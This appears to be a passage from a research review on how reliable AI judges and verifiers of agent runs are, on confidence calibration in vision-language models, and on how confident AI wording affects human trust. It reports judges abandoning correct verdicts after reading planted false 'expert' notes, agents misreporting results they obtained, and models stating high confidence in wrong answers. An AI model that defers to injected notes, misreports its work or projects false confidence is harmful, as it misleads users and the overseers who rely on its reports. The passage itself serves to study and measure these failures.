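| Judge | Failures caught, one step | Failures caught, two steps | Successes approved, one step | Successes approved, two steps |
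|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 53% | 71% | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The largest gain, 25 percentage points in failures caught and 14 in overall accuracy, was GPT-4.1 Mini's. GPT-5 gained 9 and 5.

If an agent succeeded in 40 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash would approve about 65 of the runs when judging in one step, and 27 of those (42%) would be failures. When judging in two steps, it would approve about 50, of which 14 (29%) would be failures. Even with this improvement, a developer who trained the agent on the approved runs would be using many failed runs as examples.

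Two-step judges also rejected a few more successful runs. Some of those rejections are defensible. For example, if an agent buys the first search result without comparing prices and it happens to be the cheapest item, the script records a success but a strict judge rejects the run.

Agents performed better when they received the better verdicts while working. On the website tasks, an agent completed 45% on its own, 46% with advice from an ordinary judge and 54% with advice from a two-step judge, which raised token use to 2.2 times that of the agent alone. A robot that had to assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it succeeded in 24% of attempts alone, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge's advice helped the robot finish one of the two parts more often but rarely included changing the plan.

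### A judge that found the truth and then deferred

In both of these studies, a judge might have misread a picture or overlooked a screenshot. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that worked without images. These judges could check the facts behind an agent's work directly by querying databases, opening files, running tests or searching the web.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the new records, checked their fields, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. The researchers then repeated the judgement after adding a false statement to the prompt that a domain expert had verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge ran much the same checks, again found that the work met every requirement, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. But it also wrote, "I defer to the expert's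 judgment with moderate confidence," and marked the run as a failure with a confidence of 0.7.

This is a clear example of correct facts leading to a wrong verdict, because the judge model generated the right conclusion and then rejected it.

Brown and colleagues ran the same test with four judges. Each judge assessed nearly a thousand pieces of work from five sets of tasks, and the note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it.

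| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Range across the five sets | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy when notes contradict every correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36–48% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6–48% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12–77% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3–27% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

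Overall, the note overturned about a quarter of the correct verdicts. The highest rate, 77%, comes from only 47 database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it, so ordinary accuracy tests do not measure how easily a note can change a judge's verdict.

#### How the judges went wrong

The researchers had three models compare each overturned verdict with the original judgement. The models attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals to over-trust, in which the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. One of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges under study, so the exact shares call for some caution.

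The smaller judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking too soon. In one case of stopping too soon, the judge was given a false note that an analysis of a company's employees was complete. It found a table of 12 made-up employees and rated the work 95% complete. Without the note, it went on to query the real table, found 300,024 employees, and rated the same work 25% complete.

In a test of these notes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge that the work contained a fault affected the verdict much more than asking it to check for one. But even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts across the four judges.

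#### When deferring is reasonable

An expert's opinion is evidence, and the judges were wrong about a quarter of the time without it. Judges sometimes corrected a wrong verdict after reading a note that contradicted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corrections (81) slightly outnumbered the new errors (78), and overall accuracy hardly changed when notes of both kinds were counted. In the case of the 200 records, however, the note named no fault and the judge had counted the records itself, so the note might have justified checking again but not reversing the verdict.

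Telling the judge to ignore earlier opinions therefore also makes it less likely to correct its mistakes. In a test of remedies, a one-line warning cut the share of correct verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the model corrected after seeing the note from 30% to 12%.

### Judges that check separate criteria

Some judges do much better. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system called the Universal Verifier, which breaks the judgement of an agent's run into steps:

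1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run.
2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion.
3. It examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and records what they show.
4. It scores the criteria from the agent's own account and then again with the screenshots, which take precedence where the two disagree.
5. It looks for things the agent did without being asked, such as adding a product to the cart when the user only wanted a comparison.
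6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

An early version of the Universal Verifier wrote the criteria and scored them in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The two-step method addresses this problem. The larger difference from older judges is in how the verifier searches for evidence. Older judges look at all the screenshots together or at a small selection for the whole task, so they can miss one decisive image in a long run. The Universal Verifier caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper when the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8%.

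Rosset and colleagues compared their system with two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on runs labeled by people. They had used 140 of these runs to develop the system, so the 106 runs labeled by outside annotators are the fairer test.

| Judge | Model | Failures approved, 140 runs | Failures approved, 106 runs | Successes rejected, 140 runs | Successes rejected, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
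| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

A newer model accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement. When all three systems used the same model, the Universal Verifier approved 8% of failures in the outside set, while the other two approved more than a quarter.

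The system's approvals are still less reliable than the 8% figure suggests. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs had succeeded. The system would then have approved about 12 successes and 7 failures, so more than a third of its approvals were wrong by the annotators' labels. It also rejected almost a third of the successful runs. It is slow and expensive, making 65 model calls for a typical run of 47 screenshots.

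The choice of judge can change how good an agent appears to be. The WebVoyager benchmark's own judge gave an agent based on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%. For Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, the rates were 74.6% and 37.9%, respectively.

#### People make the same mistake

The outside annotators agreed with the Universal Verifier (kappa 0.58) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the user's goal had been met, 31 of them from success to failure.

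One annotator admitted giving too much credit to runs that looked methodical. In one run, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but then chose a car that was not the cheapest on the page. The annotator had trusted the process because the setup was correct.

Some of the 34 changes may have been made out of deference to the system, like the deference to a supposed expert in the database case. But this annotator described another case in which they went back to the screenshots and found that the agent's claims were not supported.

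#### High agreement in WindowsWorld

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports even closer agreement between a judge and people. The benchmark has 181 office tasks in Windows programs, most of which require at least two programs. Each feasible task has about five intermediate checks, which people reviewed in advance. For a task of cropping a logo and emailing it, the checks include whether the file is open, the picture is square and the email has the right attachment.

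The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, marks each check and the final result separately. On 100 tasks with 518 checks, its kappa with the consensus of two annotators was 0.87 for the checks and 0.83 for the final verdicts. Li and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to the screenshots. For example, a window might cover the relevant part of the screen, or the agent might reach the right state and then minimize the program.

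The separate checks also show that partial progress is weak evidence of success. The best agent passed 50% of the intermediate checks but completed only 20% of the tasks, so a judge that relied on correct steps would approve many failures.

These results are consistent with the findings on agreement bias. Checking whether "the picture is square" is a much narrower task than deciding whether the agent did what the user wanted, and people had already removed the ambiguous checks. In the card puzzles, a conventional program combined the facts, but here a model still gives the final verdict, so it can assess every criterion well and still reach the wrong verdict.

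A list of criteria is also weak protection against a false note if the judge reads the note before it writes or applies the list. Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 derive the requirements itself, cite specific evidence for each, and pass the work only if it had evidence for all of them. The share of correct verdicts that it abandoned fell only from 18% to 16%. In another case, a judge that had read the false note confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files into the new folders. It called some of the placements "debatable but mostly reasonable" in substance, but still marked the requirement to sort the files correctly as unmet and failed the run.

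## Measurements of confidence: does it follow the evidence?

The judge that deferred to a false expert note also lowered its stated confidence. Stated confidence works as a warning only if it falls for good reasons, such as an image that is hard to read, an error in the reasoning, or doubts about the work in the model's own output. In 2026, researchers tested all three, mostly on small open models whose internal probabilities they could read.

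### Poor images

In July 2026, Ferdous used the multiple-choice design from *Bigger or Cheaper?* to test two open models of about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 food photographs. Damaged versions of the photographs imitated compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and low resolution, each at three strengths. The models gave 3,800 answers in all.

Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was nearly constant, so it was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Its internal confidence distinguished them much better in most conditions. The table gives the AUROC for each measure, where 0.5 is chance.

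| Photographs | Accuracy | Wrong answers, about | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Most of these figures depend on very few errors. On the clean photographs, the comparison is between 99 right answers and 1 wrong answer. The consistency across several kinds of damage is more convincing than any single row.

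In severe low light, accuracy fell sharply, but stated confidence was only 3 percentage points lower than on clean photographs, and internal confidence only 6 points lower. About two-thirds of the wrong answers in the table come from this condition, the only one where internal confidence gave little warning of errors. This weakens the claim in the paper's title, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving an image to the model, because a confidence threshold applied afterwards would not catch these errors.

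Even with the best of three prompts, SmolVLM produced a usable confidence figure in only one of five attempts. The AUROC of its internal confidence ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and in several conditions the result was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Internal confidence can also be uninformative on undamaged images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average token probability of 0.999 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over 2,000 answers, only 55.6% of which were right. Every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9, so a cut-off at that level would have stopped none of the mistakes. The paper suggests that short answers are partly responsible, since a single token can take almost all the probability. Tiny differences above 0.99 might still help rank the answers, but the figures are useless as estimates of how likely an answer is to be right.

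### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. Xiao and colleagues introduced one way to do this in April 2026, called VL-Calibration. The model describes the picture, reasons about it and answers. It then gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for its confidence in the description and one for its confidence in the reasoning. The method converts these into numbers between 0 and 1, here called v and r, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

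combined confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r)

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its reading of a shop sign (v) but only 0.3 to the inference that the sign identifies the city (r). The combined confidence is 0.54 / 1.2, or 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so one doubtful step greatly reduces the combined confidence.

The combined confidence score may still be too high. If the verdict is right only when both steps are right, and the reasoning has a 30% chance of being right, the verdict has at most a 30% chance, so a combined score of 45% cannot be correct. Training can compensate by adjusting the two steps' scores until the combined score matches the model's accuracy.

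#### How the training works

Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward made of three weighted parts:

- a point for a right answer
- a penalty equal to (combined confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- a penalty equal to (v − estimated visual certainty)²

The squared penalty on combined confidence is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the model's chance of being right. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it states 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 0.33.

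The last penalty uses an estimate of whether each description is correct, because the researchers had no labels for this. They covered 80% of the image patches and measured how much the probabilities of the description's tokens changed. A large change suggests the description depended on the picture. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The estimate is high when the description depends strongly on the picture and the model strongly favors particular tokens.

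Those conditions do not guarantee accuracy. A model that confidently misreads a blurred number plate could meet both, because the misreading comes from the picture. Xiao and colleagues compared the estimate with Gemini 3 Pro's judgements of 1,500 descriptions and got an AUROC of 0.746, so the visual score learns from a useful but fallible signal.

#### What improved

After training on 12,000 questions, average expected calibration error (ECE) over thirteen benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

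Better answers account for part of this. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%, which in itself makes high confidence less excessive. A fairer comparison is with RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence score. Using the same data, it reached 70.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.167. Splitting the score in two without training the visual part reduced the ECE only to 0.164, so most of the further gain came from the visual training signal. AUROC also rose, from 0.524 for the untrained model to 0.763 with VL-Calibration, so the new confidence scores separated wrong answers from right ones much better.

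Xiao and colleagues then removed the pictures from a set of mathematics problems that depended on them. The untrained model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, still very high for questions it had no way of answering. The confidence of the model trained with VL-Calibration fell much further, from 0.83 to 0.22, though its training had included a similar comparison between full and mostly covered images.

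### Does confidence depend on the reasoning?

When a model writes an argument and then gives a confidence figure, the figure can depend on the argument, but self-attention may give the argument little weight. The model could instead rely on the picture, the question and the answer. In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* with models that included untrained Qwen3-VL models and versions trained with VL-Calibration.

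#### Replacing parts of the argument

The researchers split each response into a description of the picture, the reasoning and the answer. They replaced one part at a time with alternative versions, left the rest unchanged, and compared the probabilities the model gave each confidence score from 0 to 10. They measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, and counted 0.1 or less as almost no change. The table shows how often the change was that small on four sets of mathematics problems.

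| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | With VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

These results look worse for the models than they are. The researchers asked for alternative descriptions that were still accurate and alternative reasoning that led to the same answer. If one accurate description replaces another, confidence should barely change. Replacing the answer is a better test, but some of those comparisons may be between two wrong answers, which both deserve low confidence.

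The two columns are also not quite comparable, because for VL-Calibration, Yang and colleagues averaged the change over the visual and reasoning scores. A new description might properly affect only the visual score, and the average would then understate the response.

#### Hiding the argument

In another experiment, the researchers blocked the model's attention to some or all of the description and reasoning while it produced its confidence score. The picture, question and answer remained visible. Confidence fell modestly as they hid 25%, 50% and then 75% of the description and reasoning tokens, but rose again when they hid all of them.

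Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning barely affects their stated confidence. But some of the fall and recovery may be a reaction to garbled text. Removing three-quarters of an argument's words at random garbles it, while removing all of them leaves what resembles an ordinary short answer.

#### Before and after "wait"

Models sometimes interrupt their reasoning with phrases such as "wait", "let me recheck" or "I made a mistake". At least one such phrase appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses and in 57.2% of responses from the version trained with VL-Calibration. The researchers cut the reasoning off just before each phrase and again after the sentence containing it. They measured confidence at both points, keeping the final answer the same.

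Confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49% for the trained one. Neither model's confidence fell consistently. In one example, the untrained model interrupted itself six times, reached a wrong answer and gave it a confidence of 9 out of 10.

Lower confidence is not always the right response to "wait", because the word may introduce a successful correction, and the experiment does not separate corrections from unresolved doubts. It does show that readers cannot assume the final confidence number reflects the model's visible hesitation. The trained model's confidence changed more often than the untrained model's, so training did not make confidence less responsive on this test, but it did not make the direction of the changes more consistent either.

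#### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

ECE and AUROC compare confidence with the correctness of the answer, so neither can detect whether confidence depends on the argument. Yang and colleagues propose the Trajectory-Grounding Score, or TGS, for this purpose. "Trajectory" is their word for the description, reasoning and answer together. The score has two forms:

TGS-self = average of (confidence with the argument visible − confidence with the argument hidden)

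TGS-pair = average of (confidence with a sound version − confidence with a flawed version)

Confidence here is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each and divided by 10. If a model gives scores of 7 and 9 a 50% probability each, its confidence is 0.8. Both forms of TGS range from −1 to 1.

For TGS-pair, the researchers made about 18,300 sets of sound and flawed arguments from ten benchmarks. Each flaw affected one part of the argument, such as a changed color in the description, an arithmetic error in the reasoning, or a wrong answer in place of the right one. The table gives averages over the ten benchmarks.

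| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training greatly improved ECE and AUROC but lowered both forms of TGS. The negative values mean that the trained models were slightly more confident when the whole argument was hidden, though for the smaller model the increase is within the margin of error.

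Positive and negative changes in confidence cancel out in TGS-self, so a value near zero does not prove that a model's reasoning has no effect on its confidence. Suppose a model is right half the time, and reading its own argument raises its confidence by 0.3 when it is right and lowers it by 0.3 when it is wrong. The model would be using the argument very well, but TGS-self would be zero.

TGS-pair avoids this problem, and its low values are stronger evidence. A deliberate flaw reduced confidence by only 5 to 8 points out of 100. But the flaws were small, usually affecting under 2% of the words in a description or reasoning, and another 8-billion-parameter model identified the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of pairs. For models without VL-Calibration training, high confidence was also partly justified when the answer was still right despite the flaw. This does not apply to models trained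 with VL-Calibration, because their separate scores are supposed to rate the description and the reasoning themselves.

The evidence that training made TGS-pair worse is weaker. The drop was 0.006 for the smaller model and 0.019 for the larger one, and the margins of error overlap in both cases.

#### How confidence can be calibrated without using the argument

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question. If it solves 90% of simple charts and 50% of geometry problems, it can report a confidence of 0.9 for every chart and 0.5 for every geometry problem without checking its work. These scores would be well calibrated and useful for ranking answers, but they would not show which charts the model had misread.

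The test with missing pictures suggests that VL-Calibration teaches more than this, because confidence fell sharply when the pictures were removed and the questions stayed the same. The two results are compatible if confidence depends on the picture and the question but little on the steps between them and the answer. Such a signal could help detect an unreadable photograph, but it would be much less useful when a model reads the photograph correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion.

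The benefits may also be limited to familiar kinds of question. Yang and colleagues tested the same models on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes, and on MM-Vet, which covers a wider range of visual tasks. On both, VL-Calibration slightly worsened the smaller model's ECE and improved the larger model's, while AUROC hardly changed. On GQA, the larger model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 to 0.011, a far bigger drop than on the main benchmarks.

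Some training methods use confidence to decide what the model does next. In *SAVOR* (2026), the model rates its confidence in its whole answer and in individual statements about the picture. If a score is low, it crops and enlarges part of the image before it answers or abstains. This helps only if the model has low confidence in what it has misread.

### Rescaling confidence afterwards

Another remedy requires fewer resources because it leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence figures with a formula. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (April 2026), Byun, Corbeil and colleagues tested this on questions about medical images, using eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters.

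All eight models were overconfident. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and used the agreement between its answers as its confidence. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably less overconfident, and the gap was about 30 points for both the 2-billion and the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. No prompt wording helped consistently, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

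Rescaling helped much more. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to a set of answers already marked right or wrong:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × old confidence + d))

The numbers a and d come from the marked answers. With a = 8 and d = −7, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.65 and 0.80 becomes 0.35. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed ones, such as yes-or-no questions.

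But the formula cannot change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. If a wrong diagnosis started at 0.95 and a right one at 0.80, the wrong one still ranks higher after rescaling, at 0.65 against 0.35. InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on closed questions had an AUROC of 0.522 both before and after rescaling. When a signal is this weak, good calibration mostly means giving every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy.

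#### Adding a second signal

Changing the order in which answers rank by confidence requires information beyond the stated confidence. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, which estimates whether an answer lacks support in the image. The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and a formula calculates the score by comparing the spread of meanings in the two sets. The rescaling formula includes this score as an extra term, so two answers with the same stated confidence can end up with different rescaled values.

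On open-ended questions, this method raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B. Results on closed questions were mixed, and AUROC fell slightly for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. For two of the models, the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" was a better second signal on those questions. Just 10 to 25 marked examples provided most of the benefit, but the method needs 20 extra answers per question.

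#### When conditions change

Rescaling assumes that new cases resemble the marked ones. Ferdous fitted a similar correction, called temperature scaling, on clean food photographs, where Qwen2-VL-2B was underconfident. Its stated confidence was about 0.90, but 99% of its answers were right. The correction therefore raised its confidence, which cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light, where only 22% of answers were right. If the correction doubles the log-odds, as the fitted temperature of 0.5 implies, it raises a stated confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98.

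A hospital that changes its scanner, or a company whose users start sending photographs taken at night, could have the same problem. The corrected figures would look as precise as before, and the hospital or company would need a new set of marked answers to discover that they were wrong.

### Leading models

The experiments on hidden and replaced reasoning used models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and none of the models in the medical study had more than 38 billion. Researchers outside the companies cannot block a closed model's attention to its own reasoning, so the evidence on leading models is less detailed and comes mostly from comparing their stated confidence with their accuracy.

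#### Naming what is in a picture

In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could name things in pictures, such as a species of bird, a building or a product. They measured accuracy and abstention in one run. They measured calibration in a separate run, where they asked only some of the models for a best guess and a confidence figure.

| Model | Right | Did not answer | ECE of stated confidence |
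|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 0.440 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.690 |

Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers, but it got fewer than half of the questions right. This fits its results on RadLE 2.0, where confident mistakes probably lost it many points. GPT-5.1 stated low confidence more often than the other models, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still high because it was right so rarely.

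A penalty for wrong answers would reverse the ranking of the two GPT models, as it would for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. When they answered, GPT-5.1 was right 29.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 29.5% of the time, but GPT-5.2 answered more questions and so got more wrong. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5.1 would score about −35 per hundred questions and GPT-5.2 about −39.

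The ECE figures probably exaggerate everyday overconfidence because Zhou and colleagues removed questions that all five of their screening models answered correctly and kept only some of the other easy ones. Of the questions that remained, 28% were ones that no screening model could answer. The researchers also work for Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5, the best-calibrated model in the test. The questions test local recognition, so the results show that leading models can be overconfident about a single feature even when there is nothing to combine.

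#### Difficult academic questions

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a similar measurement on 2,500 expert-level questions, 14% of which require an image. This measurement squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%.

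By February 2026, the calibration errors were 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67% for Kimi K2.5, according to Scale AI figures in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 45.9% of the time, so it would have had the same calibration error if it had claimed 96% confidence in every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.4% of the time, and its calibration error means its average stated confidence cannot have been much above 80%, which is somewhat more cautious but still far from calibrated.

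Like the questions in WorldVQA, these exaggerate overconfidence because contributors had to submit questions that earlier models got wrong. Few of the questions include images, so the figures are also only indirect evidence about visual tasks.

#### When information is missing

Wang and Rambow's *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (August 2026) comes closer to testing whether leading models' confidence follows the evidence. In its matching game, a model had to find a particular dog, basket or abstract figure in a numbered grid of pictures. The model received a full description, a single uninformative detail, or no description. With no description, it could learn about the target only by asking yes-or-no questions.

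The eight models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generally stated lower confidence when they started with less information. But their confidence still usually exceeded their accuracy, especially when they started with one detail or none. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right picture 87.5% of the time from full descriptions and 56.7% of the time when it had to ask for every detail.

More reasoning modestly improved calibration in GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, but increasing the effort from medium to high added little. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* found that models that work with the image while they reason were consistently better calibrated than other vision-language models.

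The game also let models change an earlier choice, but they did so in fewer than 2% of matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 17 changes, 13 of which corrected a mistake. GPT-5.5 also made 17 changes. About half corrected a mistake, and its confidence fell by an average of 15 points. GPT-5.4 made only six changes and ended up wrong every time, yet its confidence rose by an average of 11 points.

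## Studies of readers: how confident wording affects trust

Someone who asks a chatbot about a photograph usually cannot see the model's internal confidence or how it combined the clues, and has to judge the answer by its wording, which may hide a weak conclusion. Correct details may make the conclusion that follows more believable, so a reader who can see that a shop sign is in Portuguese may be readier to believe that the street is in Lisbon. The model may also state strong and weak inferences in the same fluent prose, so that "the sign is in Portuguese" and "this is Lisbon" sound equally certain.

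*New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a framework for studying AI hallucinations, only suggests that an authoritative style may lead readers to trust an answer or process it superficially. Both ideas are still hypotheses for chatbots' readings of photographs. The closest experiments used text questions, visual puzzles and chest X-rays.

### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

In March 2025, the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a text-only test of eight AI search tools. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts that brought up the source article in the first three results of a Google search, but the tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

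ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles. It expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) carried no warning. Copilot, which invented a forensic report in the photograph test, was much more cautious here and declined more queries than it answered. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

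The researchers ran each query once. They examined how the tools worded their mistakes, but did not study how people reacted or whether anyone believed those mistakes.

### What readers learn from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants each read 40 answers to text questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Of these people, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares their estimates with the models' internal confidence, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

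| Model | Questions | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers received little of that information. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions right. Even a reader with a realistic idea of the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated it here.

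#### Longer explanations

The other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected trust as if it did not. But long explanations did not help people spot mistakes. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the analysis moderately favored no real difference.

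#### Conversational style

A friendly style can also raise trust. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, gave 477 people a false answer from a supposed AI health assistant. One such answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and participants had one of four verification options:

- no way to check the answer
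- an icon warning that it might be wrong
- a button they could click to check it
- a button they had to click to continue

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar think this is because the style weakens the common belief that machines are mechanical and lack judgement.

Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State article about the study. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. They may have been more skeptical to begin with, though this concern does not apply to the group that had to click. Neither the paper's abstract nor the Penn State article gives effect sizes. Every answer was false, so the experiment cannot show whether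 a conversational style makes people trust true answers more.

### Correct details and wrong suggestions on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether correct details make a wrong conclusion more convincing. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not specialist radiologists, judged 80 chest X-rays each. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a written one, 20 with a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI, and 20 with both. Three radiologists had separately rated how accurate each explanation was.

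When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. This fits the hypothesis that correct details make a wrong conclusion more believable.

Inaccurate text was also persuasive. When the AI was right but its explanation was relatively inaccurate, people did better with text alone than with a heat map or with both, because they were more willing to accept the AI's suggestion. The accuracy of the explanation also mattered less for text than for heat maps. Having a written explanation may therefore have persuaded people as much as its correct details did.

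Participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on each X-ray with a written explanation, compared with 36.0 seconds on each one without any explanation, so hurrying does not seem to be why they accepted the text. They also rated the system with heat maps as 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Across all the X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, because the gains when the AI was right offset the losses when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 7.3% higher with text and a heat map than with text alone. The system was a small model trained on radiology reports, so a modern chatbot's longer and more fluent explanations could have a different effect.

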